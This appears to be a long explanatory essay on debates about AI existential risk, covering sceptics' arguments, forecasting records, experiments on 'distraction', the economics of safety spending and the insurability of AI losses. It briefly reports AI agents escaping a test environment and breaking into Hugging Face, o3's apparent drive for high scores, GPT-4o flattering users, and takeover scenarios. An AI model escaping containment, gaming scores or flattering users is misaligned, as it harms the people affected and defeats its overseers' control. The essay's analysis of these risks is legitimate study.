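Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the argument because he thinks a system can be intelligent without wanting power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people want to survive and to outrank one another because evolution favored ancestors who did. AI systems did not evolve this way, they argue, so they will lack those drives unless somebody builds them in. LeCun often points out that orangutans are nearly as smart as people but live mostly alone and have little interest in dominating anyone.

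The standard reply to people who doubt that an AI would protect itself is that a robot sent to fetch coffee would do so, if only to finish its task. LeCun answered this in an online debate with Stuart Russell and others. He said that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives, and that its designers can add terms to its objective that penalize harming people. He argued that only very foolish designers would leave those terms out.

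This is a good answer for a machine whose designers write its objective. Today's models get their goals from training instead, and OpenAI's o3 seems to have picked up a drive for high scores that neither evolution nor a designer gave it. But that is very different from a drive to dominate. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without volition.

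LeCun doesn't defend today's language models either. He wants to replace them with systems that plan toward an explicit objective and have guardrails built in. If such systems do replace language models, his objection becomes much stronger, but it would still depend on someone writing guardrails without loopholes. The agent with the bucket over its head suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

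### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to have its full effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. The essay calls AI "normal" in the sense that people can keep control of it with familiar methods, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

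Some people reject the argument mainly because they think a new AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product and organizations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Although 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The main reply to these critics, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes much of their evidence.

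Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the word "intelligence" draws attention away from what matters, which is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but vastly more power, because they have better tools. So the sensible precaution, in their view, is to limit what AI systems can do in the world, for example by monitoring them and giving each one only the access its task requires. They compare this to defending against phishing, where spam filters and browser warnings work better than software that refuses to write emails.

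The AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, replies that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users. The sepsis tool needed a hospital's approval, but doctors started using ChatGPT without asking. One study found that 76 percent used it in clinical decisions. The boldest users are the AI companies, which face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as it works. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption by hospitals won't hold that research back.

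*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, responds to the point about power by arguing that people got their tools by being intelligent, and that powerful people who aren't brilliant hire those who are. The AI Futures Project adds that monitoring works well against weak opponents. A spy agency with good computer security still has to worry about whether its own agents are loyal, and a superintelligence would be more like a disloyal agent than a phishing email.

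Both sides can cite the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI failed to contain its models, which counts against relying on control. But Hugging Face stopped them, which is the kind of defense Narayanan and Kapoor want more of. Neither fact is much evidence about a far more capable system.

### How the predictions have held up

Narayanan and Kapoor updated their view several times in 2026. In a May essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they stress that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about slow adoption therefore applies to jobs and growth, while their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. An AI system acting against human wishes wouldn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI either.

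The 2025 essay said its argument would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. This significantly narrows the claim, because the people most worried about extinction mostly expect such a discontinuity. Narayanan is not very worried about one, however, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats a valid worry but expected AI's effects to take decades.

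In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organization whose work will include measuring AI's progress toward self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers about AI, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result is compatible with Claude Opus 5.5's strong results on *TasteVal*, where people had already chosen the research problems.

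The economic part of their forecast has done well so far. As of May 2026, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Their claims about the limits of AI's abilities have done worse. They thought AI could far surpass people at few real-world cognitive tasks, because people already come close to the best possible performance on most of them. Mathematics now looks like a large exception, although it is the clearest case of work that a computer can check.

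They offered two specific predictions. AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes these as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, that is slightly premature. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus:

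| Period | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 points |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 points |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 points |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 points |

The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. In September 2026, an AI system also won Metaculus's seasonal open tournament for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but concedes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

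Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is compatible with AI systems matching the best people at forecasting. If people are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, the systems should now stop improving at about the professionals' level. If they clearly outperform the professionals over the next few seasons, the prediction is wrong, and so is one reason for thinking that superintelligence would have little advantage over us. Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

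### Klainerman on self-improvement

Klainerman also doubts that AI will surpass people at everything, but for a different reason. He accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. For example, AlphaEvolve has found better algorithms for training the language model it runs on. But people still set the goals and decide how to score the results. An intelligence explosion would require a system that keeps improving itself when given only computers, power and data.

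Klainerman compares creating AGI to making life in a laboratory. Chemists have built a bacterium's entire genome and made RNA copy itself, but after seventy years of trying, nobody has assembled a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists can make the parts work separately but can't get them to sustain one another. Klainerman also argues that training optimizes a score somebody has already chosen, while the greatest scientific advances change the question being asked. He asks what score could have led a machine from Newton's physics to Einstein's.

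The comparison with chemists trying to make a cell would seriously weaken an argument that required AI to improve itself without human help, but most versions require much less. Carlsmith's doesn't depend on how the dangerous systems came about, so a company could build them with human engineers involved at every stage. Each generation of AI also already helps people build the next, which a half-finished cell doesn't do for chemists.

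It is also unclear how much originality a takeover would require. An AI system that could never have discovered relativity might still be superhuman at hacking, fraud and running companies. Klainerman's point is stronger against scenarios where a superintelligence invents technology that nobody can imagine.

Klainerman wrote in October 2026 that handing theorem proving over to AI entirely was "still far from today's reality". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the next month. A human guided it, so it doesn't contradict him, but a complete handover now looks closer. His deeper claim is that proofs are not the heart of mathematics. The mathematician Niels Abel proved that no general formula of a certain kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, and his explanation transformed algebra while Abel's proof was mostly forgotten. Jacob Tsimerman, who won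 a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will soon supply new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. They should be able to tell who is right within a few years by whether mathematicians start to build theories on concepts that an AI system introduced.

Some of his confidence depends on his philosophical belief that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. No benchmark could confirm or refute that belief.

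His worries are closer to his opponents' than his title suggests. He thinks the urgent danger is people using AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or exercise force, and he includes failures of control that involve no malice. Several of these dangers also appear in the arguments about misuse and gradual disempowerment. He has no sympathy for a movement to halt AI research, but he wants companies to build tools for science and medicine instead of machines that surpass people at everything, and MIRI would be very glad if they did.

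### Probabilities without a record

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two good ways to get a probability. A car insurer counts past accidents, and a poker player calculates from the rules of the game. AI forecasters can do neither, because there are no past AI takeovers to count and no accurate model of one. They have to rely on personal judgment, which varies by orders of magnitude between people, and giving a figure such as "10 percent" makes their guess look like a measurement.

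Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or it wasn't, and more observations settled the matter. Nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor group AI takeover with the asteroid and call it a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research may be able to show that.

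The surveys support part of this complaint. The public's answers differed greatly depending on whether people gave odds or percentages, so no insurer would use them to set a premium.

The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are hardly more consistent. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent, and another quarter put it above 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, yet governments prepare for one despite such disagreement.

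The AI Futures Project objects to treating a danger as zero merely because it is very uncertain. One of its examples is from March 3, 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. One group saw exponential growth and expected a pandemic. The other noted that the world usually doesn't change very fast and that the alarming forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. The second way of thinking is right most of the time, but relying on it that month would have been a disaster.

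An official who ignores a risk because nobody can quantify it is in practice treating it as small, which is also a guess that no past data supports. COVID-19 is a convenient example to choose in hindsight, though, and pandemics, unlike AGI catastrophes, had happened before.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty and to make society more resilient. Both policies make sense whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten. The two sides disagree about measures that would require large sacrifices, such as stopping the development of superintelligence, which may be worthwhile if the risk is one in ten but not if it is one in a thousand.

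### Distraction and self-interest

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Money, expertise and political attention are limited, so spending them on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for dealing with biased decisions, deepfake pornography and lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who think influential plans for governing AI have already made such harms less visible.

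Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* argues that people get caught up in debating exactly how a chatbot would make a pathogen that kills everyone, and forget about disasters that humanity would survive, such as a war with AI on both sides. This objection is particularly relevant to insurers, because survivable disasters are the ones that lead to claims.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Talk of extinction may attract investors, and it makes the companies' executives seem like the natural people to advise governments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this reasoning. Talk of extinction may not have caused the boom in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the boom, which then made people worry. Even if the talk did add to the hype, critics would need separate evidence that the hype took anything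 away from work on present harms.

Critics also suspect companies of opposite motives. Some see their warnings as a sales pitch, while others, according to Breakthrough Journal, think companies call for slower progress to escape a ruinously expensive race. Since the same warning could serve either purpose, it is hard to learn much from guessing at motives. It is reasonable to discount what chief executives say about extinction, whether alarming or reassuring, and to give more weight to people who don't profit from the belief, some of whom, including Bengio, are very worried.

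### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Researchers can test the distraction charge, at least as it applies to the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

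Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject matter but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

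These are the effects of reading the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
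| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on immediate harm should be negative, but only one of the seven is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, by about 5 percent of the width of the scale, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one per category. That study included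 no Britons, so a small effect in Britain remains possible. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

However, participants in the experiments can rate both kinds of harm as serious without giving anything up, whereas a legislative committee that spends its spring on superintelligence can't spend the same weeks on deepfakes. The experiments also didn't examine what lobbyists say in private meetings, or whether a company's warnings about the distant future help it avoid rules about its current products. Testing for these effects would require evidence such as records of hearings, bills, research grants and lobbying from before and after extinction became a common topic.

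Nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health, may be a better way to get the public's attention than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that these harms do more to raise concern. They also observed that years of warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public action.

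That was before September 2026, when, Klainerman reports, Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic drew more than 170 million views within days and politicians began to talk about aggressive federal oversight. Extinction warnings can evidently now reach legislators, but oversight of AI companies could also reduce present harms, so the attention may have helped the causes that critics feared it would crowd out.

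## How much is it worth spending to reduce a small chance of extinction?

A family insures its house without expecting a fire, because even a small chance of a large loss is a cost. The simplest measure of that cost is the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. In the earlier example, it was $3,000 a year for each house. The usual argument for acting on extinction risk before anyone knows whether the risk is real is based on the same calculation, with the loss measured in lives instead of dollars.

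Deciding how much to spend on reducing a small chance of extinction requires a price for a life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that price, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $86,000.

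People could spread the payments over a decade or two, and the money would protect all their remaining years, perhaps 40 of them. The sum is only a rough guide, because the $10 million figure is based on much smaller risks and people's willingness to pay for safety is limited by their wealth.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this price to AI safety. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. The two cases also differ because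 people who stayed home lowered their own risk, whereas anyone who pays for AI safety research shares the benefit with the whole world.

In the model, society goes through a dangerous period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety. If they spend x on safety, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

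Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Each additional year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part that remained.

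People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones calculates that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Lower value | Optimal spending | Higher value | Optimal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
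| Risk without spending | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 2% | 23.2% of GDP |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Length of the dangerous period | 5 years | 16.9% | 20 years | 10.2% |

Both very weak and very strong spending lower the optimum, since weak spending buys little and strong spending finishes most of the job early.

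Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

### When the money achieves too little

Jones's rule of thumb is that people should spend nothing unless the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP.

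For the last of these numbers, Jones values the average American's remaining life at about 120 times a year's consumption by the end of the ten years, so removing half a percentage point of risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. But if a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk, perhaps because nobody knows which research would help, the product falls to 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6. Even the first dollar spent on safety would then buy only 60 cents' worth of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero, although the risk is still 1 percent and lives are worth as much as before.

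However, this rule contains a mistake that affects all of Jones's percentages. It multiplies the benefit by ten because people spend for ten years, but the total cost is also ten times as high, so the 10 should cancel out. For example, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Without the 10, the baseline product is 0.3 and optimal spending is zero. Optimal spending would probably be zero in most of the simulations too, since they assume a risk of at most 2 percent. Jones used the same formula in slides from August 2025.

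With the correction, Jones's ten-year results hold for risks ten times as high, because the model depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year would be optimal for a 10 percent risk over the decade, which is roughly Hubinger's estimate, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk.

In the slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year easy to justify, but if the risk is 1 percent, the money would have to reduce it more than his baseline assumptions imply. The spending comes to about $300 per American, so a year of it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. The baseline assumptions imply less than half that reduction. But they describe spending on the scale of the whole economy, and the first few projects could be much better value than the average. A reliable way to detect hidden goals in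 a model might easily be worth $100 billion, while a method that stops working on more capable models might be worth almost nothing. There is little evidence about how much safety spending reduces the risk, which makes this the weakest part of the case for very large spending.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) instead estimate how much complete safety would be worth. In one of their scenarios, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone immediately and a similar chance of doing so after 50 years. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid both risks. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but that conclusion also depends on whether more investment would reduce the risk.

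### Adding future generations

Jones's baseline counts only people who are alive now. Jones also added one future generation of the same size, valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This raised optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. With the cost corrected, the same addition raises optimal spending from zero to about 5 percent.

Longtermists, who think that protecting the long-term future should be a moral priority, would add far more than one generation. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that is 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save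 someone from dying of malaria. Saving 100 million people at that price would cost $500 billion.

Many people reject the premise, because they don't think it is a loss if someone who might have existed never does. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add that the argument would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept.

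In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on the interests of people alive today, justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They add that concern for future generations could still persuade voters to pay for things that do little for people today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization.

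### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Suppose a stranger asks for $1,000 for a project that has a one in a trillion chance of preventing human extinction. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, the donation saves 10,000 lives in expectation, whereas $1,000 of bed nets saves a fifth of a life. A donor who maximizes expected value would give the stranger the money, although nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from no chance. Another stranger could win the money just by claiming that more future lives are at stake. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of vast gains or losses determine decisions.

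Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, would ignore probabilities that are small enough. One problem with this rule is that the chance of dying on a short drive is less than one in a million, so someone who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt.

Fanaticism is a much weaker objection when the estimated chance of extinction is 1 percent or more, since people routinely insure their houses against a 1 percent risk. The lives of people alive today are enough on their own to justify spending. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 would make eliminating the risk worth $38,000 to each American, or about $500 a year until then.

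The objection still has some force, because a decision depends on how much the spending changes the risk. A government that spends $100 billion needs to lower the risk by 3 in 100,000, the sort of change that road safety rules deal with. A donor who gives $1,000 needs to lower it by only about one in three trillion, which sounds a lot like the stranger's project. The difference is that many small donations can add up to a measurable reduction in a substantial risk, much as votes add up to an election result. If the risk is zero, as some critics think it may be, the donations can't reduce it.

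### Thorstad's criticisms

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but criticizes how longtermists count them. Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for the whole billion years. Thorstad points out that it could still die out in any later century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

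If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating all of this century's risk but none of the later risk raises that average to five. The gain is one century of human life, which is a huge benefit but far less than ten million centuries.

Risks from other sources matter for the same reason. Thorstad reworked a study of a $250 billion program to prevent biological catastrophes. One version of the study estimated that each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Including a total existential risk of 20 percent per century raised that cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. The third mistake is to ignore population change, which could make future generations much smaller than longtermists assume.

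Longtermists can reply that the risk may be high now but fall permanently later, for instance because an aligned superintelligence protects humanity from other dangers. If so, surviving this century could secure an enormous future. That is possible, but it assumes a lot about the next million years.

Thorstad's corrections make the longtermist argument less extreme, but it still has some force. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so if eliminating this century's risk gains one extra century of human life, future people add perhaps two or three times as much value as they do. That is not very different from Jones's single future generation. The corrections don't affect the case based only on people alive today, who would lose their lives in an extinction this century whether or not humanity would have died out in the next one.

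### The cost of waiting

Some precautions would delay AI and any cures it might bring. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom calculates that if a successful superintelligence stopped aging, average remaining life expectancy could rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase the average person's expected remaining life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

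That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be about 33 percent. The calculation also assumes that a small chance of an extremely long life makes up for a near-certainty of dying soon, which few people would accept. When Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research progresses, delaying superintelligence is often best, though usually by less than ten years.

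A one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population, if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death that year. Even on that generous assumption, the delay would save more living people in expectation than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Such a reduction is impossible if the total risk is 0.38 percent, but plausible if it is 10 percent and the year is used well.

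The answer also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, Jones finds that a 33 percent risk is acceptable. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or lower. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk in this second case rises to about 25 percent.

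Some precautions don't delay AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, without reducing what it uses to develop more capable models. In a scenario with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 14 percent without delaying any new capability, though customers get less service in the meantime. The scenario assumes that safety research is quite effective, so, like Jones's model, it leaves open how effective that research really is.

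### Why a company spends too little

Safety from extinction is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could lower the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points for $1 billion. The reduction would be worth about $34 billion to Americans alone. But it would protect only $10 million of expected value for the company's shareholders, and counting the lives of 10,000 employees would add $1 million. The company would lose money on a precaution worth 34 times its cost, unless the law or a contract made it pay for the risk it imposes on others. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure.

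Competition leads AI companies to take more risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that the same catastrophe would destroy. Each counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals, and each can win customers by finishing first. In the model, they complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that maximized their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent.

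The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions, so the model illustrates the incentive but doesn't estimate the danger. Even though the common rule counts only the companies' own losses, companies move far more slowly under it than they do in the race. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals have little reason to slow down as much. The same problem affects voluntary promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligence.

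Self-interest is sometimes enough to make AI companies slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up or pause at any time, and that both lose all future profits in a disaster. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and each is willing to hold back without a government telling it to. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a company can build a lead before its rival responds. The companies must also recognize the danger. Even then, they weigh only their own profits against it, so they may keep racing at a level of risk much too high for everyone else.

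## Why should insurers care about a loss they could never pay?

An insurer could sell extinction cover at any price without losing money, but the cover would be worthless to the buyer, because no claimant, insurer or court would be left afterward. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilizational scale, but most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic. Insurers have reason to care first about those lesser events, because they could bankrupt an insurer while there are still people to pay, and some may have the same causes as extinction.

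### Six tests of insurability

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI risks by six criteria, condensed from eight that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The paper scores a chatbot's false statement and the failure of a model that many companies rely on. The last column applies the same criteria to extinction.

| Criterion | A chatbot's false statement | Failure of one widely used model | Extinction |
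|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Yes | Partly | No |
| Losses are independent of one another | Yes | No | No |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Yes | No | No |
| Some premium suits both buyer and insurer | Yes | No | No |
| Intentional acts and moral hazard play little part | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. That loss is easy to insure because it was small, it didn't affect other companies' chatbots, and an insurer can test how often a chatbot makes things up before setting a price.

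A widely used model is harder to insure because one change reaches all of its users. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because many people found that it flattered them and encouraged their delusions. Leung and colleagues contrast this kind of failure with a hurricane, which starts outside the insured businesses and whose wind speed insurers can measure. A model failure has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. As with the houses in the dry valley, a premium that covered the worst case would be more than customers would pay.

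Extinction clearly fails four of the tests. Published estimates of its probability differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Every policyholder would suffer the loss at once, and no sum of money would cover it. It also fails the test about premiums, because no sensible customer would pay one, even though an insurer would accept any amount.

The other two scores are debatable. An AI catastrophe would be an accident for most people, but it would depend heavily on the decisions of a few developers who know about the danger. Insurance would hardly make those developers more careless, since their own lives would be at risk, but some of them already accept that risk without insurance.

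Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen makes a similar distinction, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He considers operational errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses, but he sees failures that hit many organizations at once, and extreme scenarios with little historical data, as much harder to insure.

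### How much could private insurers pay?

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the largest single private insurance policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants, pay out at most a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several policies, but Trout puts the most that any company can get in total at about $20 billion. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

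US property and casualty insurers, which cover things like buildings, cars and liability, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is roughly what insurers would have left after paying everything they expect to owe. By Trout's rough estimate, the limits on all their policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion. If every policy had to pay in full at once, the surplus would cover two to four cents of each dollar owed. As with the pool of separate houses, insurers rely on most policies not paying out in the same year.

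| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Most cover that one company can get | $20 billion |
| Damage from natural disasters worldwide in 2025 | $220 billion |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion |
| Cost of COVID-19 to the United States | $20 trillion |
| Value of all American lives, at $10 million each | $3,400 trillion |

The natural disaster figure comes from Swiss Re, as cited in The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*. Insurers paid for only about half of that damage. The COVID-19 estimate is from Trout and colleagues. If insurers gave their whole surplus to the American public after a disaster, each person would get about $3,200.

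The $20 billion limit is for dangers that insurers have studied for decades, and they offer much less cover for AI. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

### Disasters with the same causes

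Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against an existential risk. But he argues that if survivable catastrophes are correlated with existential ones, reducing the risk of survivable catastrophes should also reduce existential risk. An insurer that covers damage from an AI system's cyberattacks has a reason to make the developer prevent them, and the same precautions might also prevent an existential catastrophe.

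For this argument to work, a precaution has to act on a cause that the two disasters share, so correlation between them isn't quite enough. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. Better containment would have prevented that loss, and if it also worked on far more capable systems, it would make a takeover harder. But a company that keeps a second provider's model as a backup will only lose less money in an outage, which does nothing to stop a takeover.

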